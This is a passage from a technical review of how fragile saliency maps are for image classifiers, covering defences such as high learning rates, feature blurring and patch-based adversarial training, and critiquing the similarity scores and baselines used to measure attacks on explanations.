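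That is curvature with respect to the weights, while the stability of a map depends on changes to the image. The two are related because the first layer multiplies the image by its weights, so a small change in the weights can have much the same effect as a small change in the image. Earlier work that Mehrpanah and colleagues build on expresses this as

$$c\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x z\|^2 \le \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta z\|^2,$$

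where $z$ stands for the network's outputs and $c$ depends on its weights and activities. A network whose outputs react weakly to its weights must then also react weakly to the image, unless $c$ is small. Their argument assumes that $c$ doesn't fall as the learning rate rises, which they checked on a small network for handwritten digits. It predicts an average trend, not the stability of any particular map.

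The attack may be too weak to measure the full sensitivity of the ReLU networks. Earlier attacks on gradient maps replaced ReLU with softplus. This one doesn't, because Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the logarithm of the class probability, which has non-zero second derivatives even in a ReLU network. But inside a linear region those derivatives come only from the final conversion of scores into probabilities, so an attack that follows them can miss a nearby border where the gradient jumps.

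### Attention maps on transformers

Users of vision transformers often look at attention weights instead of gradients. These weights describe how much the network uses each patch of the image, so the map has one score per patch. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training methods that stabilise gradient maps often fail to stabilise attention maps, and can make them less stable.

They trace this to the softmax function, which forces the weights to add up to 1. Two maps that spread attention evenly over all patches are identical, while two maps that each put all of it on a different single patch are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. A high learning rate lets attention concentrate on fewer patches, so an attacker can shift it further. In one example from an ordinarily trained network, the attack concentrated almost all the attention on a single patch.

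Removing the normalisation restored the benefit of the high learning rate, at least with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The result depended heavily on the activation function, and a transformer without normalisation can't reuse existing trained weights. Raising the softmax temperature, which evens out the softmax weights, also makes the maps more stable, but an almost uniform map gives the user very little information.

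### Smoothing across space inside the network

A more direct test of spatial smoothing comes from Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. They add a small block to the network that blurs each channel $A$ of an early layer with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter $G$, recombines the channels, and adds the result to the original:

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G(A)\big).$$

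The unblurred activities still pass through, so the block encourages smoothness without enforcing it.

Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the blurring block. They didn't train a network with the block but without adversarial training, so the comparison can show what blurring adds to adversarial training, but not what it does by itself.

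Adversarial training made the gradient and integrated-gradients maps more similar before and after random noise was added to the images. Blurring increased this similarity further, most clearly on Imagenette. The study also measured relative output stability, the largest relative change in the map divided by the change in the network's raw class scores. The table gives this measure for the plain gradient, and lower values are better.

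| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary / adversarial / with blurring | Relative output stability: ordinary / adversarial / with blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.9% / 79.9% / 80.3% | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% / 80.5% / 80.8% | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| Imagenette | 96.3% / 70.8% / 66.6% | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

By this measure, adversarial training made the maps worse and blurring partly reversed this. The ratio is hard to interpret because adversarial training is meant to keep the class scores steady. If those scores change less, the denominator shrinks, and the ratio can rise even when the map has become more stable.

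The ablations make the benefit of blurring look less dependable. On CIFAR-10, the ratio exceeded that of ordinary training by 0.22 without blurring, 0.21 with the blurring block after the network's first stage, 0.23 with it after the second, and 0.24 with it after the third. A mean filter worked better than the Gaussian one on Imagenette but slightly worse than no filter on CIFAR-10. For integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, both mean and median filters gave a worse ratio than adversarial training alone.

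Most of the accuracy loss came from adversarial training. Blurring reduced accuracy by another 4.2 percentage points on Imagenette, but not on the two small-image datasets.

Of 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, 58% found the blurred network's maps the most comprehensible of the three, and 27% chose those from adversarial training alone. But Bhusal and colleagues did not test any explanation attacks, so it is unknown whether blurring helps against them.

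### Patches or single pixels in adversarial training

Gong, Dou and Farnia did run explanation attacks, and their study comes closest to separating spatial structure from adversarial training. They start from the effect of a small attack on the training error $\ell$. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the worst case again depends on an L1 norm:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x + \delta) \approx \ell(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_1.$$

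Ordinary adversarial training is roughly the same as penalizing the sum of the absolute gradient scores, which favours maps with few high-scoring pixels.

Changing the limit on the attack changes the penalty. If the limit applies to the length of the change in each patch $P$, the penalty becomes

$$\epsilon \sum_P \|\nabla_P\,\ell(x)\|_2,$$

and whole patches tend to fade together. A third version, the elastic net, adds a penalty on the squared scores and ignores position altogether.

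They trained EfficientNet classifiers on Imagenette with each penalty and attacked the gradient maps. All three versions of adversarial training made the maps much more robust than ordinary training did, even when the ordinary network used SmoothGrad or Sparsified SmoothGrad. The patch penalty and the elastic net did slightly better than the single-pixel penalty. Since the elastic net has no spatial term, an improvement of that size doesn't require grouping pixels.

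The patch penalty is also a limited form of spatial smoothing. It depends only on the length of the gradient within a patch, so neighbouring scores of 0.7 and −0.7 receive the same penalty as two scores of 0.7. It favours maps concentrated on certain patches but doesn't make the scores inside them agree.

Accuracy was 89.0% after ordinary training. With the single-pixel penalty, it was 90.5% at the weakest setting and 78.9% at the strongest. It ranged from 83.8% to 87.6% with the patch penalty and from 84.5% to 87.7% with the elastic net. A mild penalty therefore need not reduce accuracy, though a strong one can.

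Levine and colleagues reported in 2019 that standard adversarial training did not make saliency maps robust. The later results suggest that it helps, but falls far short of making them fully robust. In Mehrpanah and colleagues' test, ResNet-50 maps were about twice as sensitive after adversarial training as after training with the high learning rate.

### Choosing a defence

Softplus smoothing can be used to explain an existing network if the smoothed copy still classifies well. It takes a single pass and has withstood an adaptive attack. SmoothGrad keeps the original network but takes 10 to 50 passes, or thousands if the user wants a guarantee. For someone who can retrain the network, a high learning rate needs less computation. It reduced attack success on ResNet-50 without lowering accuracy or slowing each training step, although nobody has yet shown that this works at the scale of the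 full ImageNet dataset.

The evidence for smoothing across space is weaker because the decisive experiment is missing. That experiment would involve training four networks, one for each combination of with or without adversarial training and with or without feature blurring, and running the same adaptive attack on the maps of each. If roughness causes the fragility, blurring alone should make the attack markedly less successful.

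## Measurement studies: how far the fragility depends on the similarity score

Whether an attack on a saliency map counts as successful depends on the score used to compare the maps from before and after the attack. The most common scores don't measure how far saliency has moved, so they penalise rough maps more than smooth ones and could make rough maps look more fragile than they are.

### A shift of one pixel

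A 224 by 224 map could have 1,000 equally salient pixels scattered over the even-numbered columns, counting from 0, and zeros everywhere else. If a small change to the image moved each salient pixel one place to the right, a viewer would hardly notice, but the top-1000 intersection would be 0% because every salient pixel would be in an odd-numbered column. A score that accepts a match anywhere in the 3 by 3 window around a pixel would be 100%.

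Sums over 8 by 8 blocks don't change. The first block covers columns 0 to 7, so a pixel in an even column stays in its block when it moves one place to the right. Averaging over these blocks would therefore turn an overlap of 0% into a perfect match, even though the saliency still moved by one pixel.

The table compares this shift with three other changes. In the solid map, the 1,000 salient pixels form a rectangle 40 pixels wide and 25 high.

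| Change | Top-1000 intersection | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Match within a 3 by 3 window | Shift of the centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered map moves 1 pixel | 0% | −0.02 | 100% | 1 pixel |
| Solid map moves 1 pixel | 97.5% | 0.97 | 100% | 1 pixel |
| Solid map moves 100 pixels | 0% | −0.02 | 0% | 100 pixels |
| Unrelated scattered map replaces the first | about 2% | about 0 | about 17% | about 4 pixels |

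Top-k intersection and rank correlation give the same result when a scattered map moves one pixel as when a solid map moves 100. Both scores are also slightly lower when the scattered map moves one pixel than when an unrelated map replaces it. An experiment that uses only these scores can therefore make a map look fragile just because it is scattered.

*Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses top-k intersection, cosine similarity and Kendall's rank correlation. Shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way would leave all three scores unchanged, so none of them depends on which pixels are neighbours.

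Structural similarity does use position, because it compares the maps window by window. In the scattered example, the average score and the contrast within most windows hardly change, but the term that compares the pattern inside each window pixel by pixel falls to about zero. Structural similarity can therefore penalize a one-pixel shift nearly as heavily as top-k intersection does.

The centre of mass has the opposite weakness. Two unrelated scattered maps have almost the same centre because both cover the whole picture. The centre also stays in place when saliency in the middle of an image splits equally between the left and right edges. A large shift in the centre therefore shows that saliency has moved, but the map can also change a lot while the centre barely moves.

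### Scores that accept a near miss

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that strict scores create a false sense of fragility. Let $S$ be the top $k$ pixels of the original map, $T$ those of the new map, and $N_w(S)$ all pixels within a window of $2w + 1$ by $2w + 1$ around any pixel in $S$. Their locality-sensitive scores are

$$\frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}.$$

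The first is the share of the original top pixels with a new top pixel nearby, and the second is the share of the new top pixels with an original top pixel nearby. With $w = 0$, both equal the ordinary top-k intersection.

They also define tolerant rank correlations, which first replace each pixel's score with the average over its window. They prove that this smoothing never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps. The smoothing is much like region averaging, but with a window that moves from pixel to pixel. Region averaging followed by a strict score therefore resembles using a tolerant score on the original map, so part of the stability that superpixels add may come from ignoring small shifts.

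Tolerance also admits more accidental matches. If two maps each scatter $k$ top pixels at random over $n$ positions, the expected exact overlap is $k/n$. With a window of $m$ pixels, the expected score is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)^m.$$

For 1,000 top pixels in a 224 by 224 map, the 3 by 3 window raises the overlap expected by chance from 2% to 17%. A 7 by 7 window, the size Kamath and colleagues use for ImageNet, raises it to about 62%.

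### How much fragility disappears

Kamath and colleagues tested integrated gradients on handwritten digits, clothing, traffic signs, flowers and ImageNet photographs. The table shows results for four of these datasets under Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack and under random noise. The last column gives the level the formula above predicts for scattered, unrelated maps.

| Dataset and window | Change to the image | Exact overlap | Original top pixels with a new one nearby | New top pixels with an original one nearby | Chance level: exact / window |
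|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 by 3 | Attack | 46% | 94% | 62% | 13% / 71% |
| MNIST, 3 by 3 | Noise | 74% | 98% | 88% | 13% / 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 by 3 | Attack | 38% | 94% | 91% | 13% / 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 by 3 | Noise | 54% | 95% | 94% | 13% / 71% |
| Flowers, 5 by 5 | Attack | 18% | 51% | 41% | 6% / 79% |
| Flowers, 5 by 5 | Noise | 82% | 97% | 97% | 6% / 79% |
| ImageNet, 7 by 7 | Attack | 5% | 32% | 28% | 2% / 62% |
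| ImageNet, 7 by 7 | Noise | 31% | 85% | 85% | 2% / 62% |

Most of the apparent fragility under noise disappears when the similarity score allows for small shifts in position. On ImageNet, only 31% of the top pixels stay in exactly the same place, but 85% have a counterpart within three pixels. This agrees with Ghorbani and colleagues' observation that noise scrambles small areas of the map but leaves its overall shape intact.

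The attack on the clothing pictures also produced mainly local shifts. For digits, the result depends on the direction of the comparison. Almost every original top pixel has a new one beside it, which alone would make the attack look nearly harmless, but 38% of the new top pixels are away from the original ones.

In Kamath and colleagues' results, a tolerant score removes much of the effect of noise but leaves most of the effect of a deliberate attack on large photographs. On ImageNet, about 70% of the top pixels have no counterpart within three pixels after the attack. Their conclusion that the fragility of saliency maps is an effect of fragile scores is therefore too strong.

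These figures may also understate what an attacker could do, since the top-k attack is designed to lower exact overlap. When Kamath and colleagues targeted the tolerant score instead, the attack became weaker by both scores. They suggest that attacking a tolerant score may need fundamentally different ideas. On ImageNet, though, the existing centre-of-mass attack left only 21% of the original top pixels with a new top pixel nearby, against 32% for the top-k attack.

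The choice of score can change which network looks more stable. For integrated gradients on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with random noise, exact overlap was 26% after ordinary training and 19% after adversarial training, but with the 7 by 7 window it was 71% and 73%. For the plain gradient, the ordinarily trained network did better by both scores, but its lead shrank from 21 percentage points with exact overlap (38% against 17%) to 7 with the window (79% against 72%).

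### Diverse top pixels

The second new score addresses maps whose top pixels cluster in one small area even though the image has several important parts. Kamath and colleagues choose the highest-scoring pixel, exclude the window around it, choose the best remaining pixel, and continue until they have $k$. They compare these "diverse" pixels before and after the attack, again counting nearby pixels as matches.

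In one flower picture, the exact overlap was 14%. Selecting diverse pixels and counting matches within a 5 by 5 window raised the score to 95%. But 1,000 such windows contain 25,000 positions, counting overlaps, and the picture has only 16,384 pixels. When the selected pixels are spread out, their windows cover most of the picture, so almost any two maps would score highly.

The ImageNet results have the same problem. Under the top-k attack, the diverse scores were 73% and 75%, but random pixels would score 62%, and spreading those pixels out would raise that score because their windows would overlap less. The diverse scores are therefore little evidence that the two maps agree.

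### What a fair baseline would be

The attacked ImageNet maps score well below 62% because real top pixels cluster. If the two maps were solid 40 by 25 rectangles at random positions, the 3 by 3 window would raise their expected agreement only from about 2.0% to 2.3%, whereas it raises agreement to 17% for scattered pixels. Tolerant scores therefore overstate agreement between scattered maps by counting more accidental matches, while exact scores understate it when pixels shift slightly.

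No single formula gives the right baseline, because it depends on how the maps cluster and where objects usually appear. Most photographs have their subject near the middle, so maps of unrelated photographs will often overlap. The most direct way to get a baseline is to compute the score between maps of different photographs, using the same network and explanation method. The scores of the attacked maps can then be compared with it. Kamath and colleagues report no such baseline.

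How to interpret an overlap score also depends on how many top pixels are compared. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which compares the explanations of different models, reports exact overlap for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features. Randomly placed features would overlap by those same percentages on average, so an overlap of 30% would be well above chance for the top 5% but barely above it for the top 25%.

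Some studies of tabular data include random scores as a control. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each explanation method 50 times on the same input and counted how many of the top-ranked features could be reliably told apart. On one dataset, random scores did at least as well as the method DiCE on 82% of inputs. Such a control can reveal that a method is no better than chance, but for images the random scores should be clustered in the same way as real saliency maps.

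### What people notice

Kamath and colleagues also tested the scores against human judgement. Participants saw a flower photograph with two integrated-gradients maps, one for the original image and one for an attacked or noisy copy, and did not know which was which. They could choose one of four answers: both maps explained the image well and were similar, both explained it well but were dissimilar, only one explained it well, or neither did.

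In the main example, where exact overlap was 34% and the tolerant score was 93%, Kamath and colleagues counted 70% of the answers as agreeing with the tolerant score. That share was 81% in a second attacked example, with an overlap of 8% and a tolerant score of 52%, and 94% for a noisy image.

How the survey grouped its answers weakens this evidence. The answer "Both explain the image well, but are dissimilar" and a preference for the altered map both counted in favour of the tolerant score. Only a preference for the original counted in favour of exact overlap. The survey therefore shows that many altered maps still looked like plausible explanations, but not that people thought the maps were similar. The survey was probably also small, since the percentages correspond to 19 and 22 answers out of 27 for the attacks and 29 out of 31 for noise.

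A plausible map can still mislead. If an attack moves the saliency from a flower's centre to its petals, both maps highlight the flower, but someone who wants to know which part the network used would draw a different conclusion from each.

### Taking the network's output into account

All these scores compare only the maps. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argued that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes, even if the predicted class doesn't. They proposed relative output stability, which Bhusal and colleagues later used, and a version that divides the change in the map by the change in the network's internal activity. In their illustration, slightly altered inputs kept their predicted class, but some of them produced internal activity more like that of the other class.

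Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, use the output to decide which images to compare. An image $\tilde{x}$ counts as similar to $x$ only if

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho,$$

where $F_y$ is the raw score of the predicted class $y$. Their measure is the average Euclidean distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of such images, and a lower value means a more robust method. They present this as the first robustness measure based on what the network itself treats as similar, although Agarwal and colleagues had already brought the network's outputs and internal activity into the measurement.

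To find similar images, they train a generative adversarial network for each test image. One part generates images, and the other is trained to distinguish them from copies of the original. Further terms in the training objective control the class and its raw score.

The study tested eight explanation methods on digits, CIFAR-10 and chest radiographs, using one well-trained and one badly trained network for each dataset. The CIFAR-10 networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. An existing measure, which compares an image's map with those of nearby training images, ranked the methods differently for the two networks. Integrated gradients came last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the badly trained one. The new measure gave the same ranking for both networks on every dataset.

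We would expect a constant ranking if the measure reflected only the methods, but the scale of the maps could also explain it. As defined, the measure doesn't rescale the maps, so a method that produces small scores will tend to look robust. If the methods' typical scales keep the same order on both networks, their ranking may stay the same too.

The limit on the output is also loose. Kiourti and colleagues use $\delta = 5$ in their examples. If the other raw scores stay fixed, a fall of 5 in the predicted class's score divides its odds against any other class by $e^5$, or about 148. As they print it, the extra term in the generator's objective is zero once the score has fallen by at least $\delta$, so it pushes images towards the limit instead of keeping them below it. They report that the generated images still stayed within the limit.

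More importantly, similar outputs don't guarantee similar gradients. The gradient map of the two-pixel classifier flips between (0.501, 0.500) and (0.500, 0.501) although the score stays the same, and Dombrowski and colleagues' attacks kept the class probabilities nearly constant. Requiring similar outputs excludes some unfair comparisons, but output differences don't explain the map changes in these attacks. An average over generated images is also weak evidence about the worst image an attacker could find.

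Internal activity is more informative in the two-pixel example. One hidden unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and its activity falls from 0.001 to 0. Agarwal and colleagues measure changes as percentages, so this counts as a 100% change, which shows that the network has switched to a different linear formula. But they also measure changes in the map as percentages, and a percentage change is undefined for a pixel whose score was zero.

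### Whether the map or the network is at fault

The idea that a changed map can be correct is older than these measures. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) warned that a saliency map explains the network only locally, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Ghorbani and colleagues defend the gradient map by saying that their attacks expose fragility in the network rather than a flaw in the explanation method. Lim and colleagues mostly blame networks with very uneven decision boundaries.

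This defence works only if the user wants to know the effect of tiny changes to single pixels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accepts that the gradient is correct in that sense but argues that such a map can't contain all the causes of a prediction. A doctor who asks which part of a scan led to a diagnosis usually wants to know what would happen if that part looked different. That is a much larger change, so even a correct gradient map may be unsuitable for this purpose.

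The intervention experiments also show that the fragility depends on both the network and the explanation method. SmoothGrad makes maps more stable without changing the network, and training with a high learning rate makes the plain gradient more stable without changing the explanation method.

A saliency map should be stable, but it should also depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests for this by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and checking whether the map changes. A map that stays the same can't help find faults in what the network has learned.

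*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) considers explanations that tell people how to change their input to get a better decision. It proves that for some continuous functions, any method that always gives such advice must produce explanations that change discontinuously at some inputs.

For example, suppose that a system with a single input $x$ approves an application when $|x| \ge 1$, and that the applicant can change $x$ by at most 1. At $x = 0.01$ only an increase can succeed, and at $x = -0.01$ only a decrease can, so the advice must be positive just above zero and negative just below it. If the advice changes continuously, it must be zero at $x = 0$. It then recommends no change there, even though moving by 1 in either direction would lead to approval.
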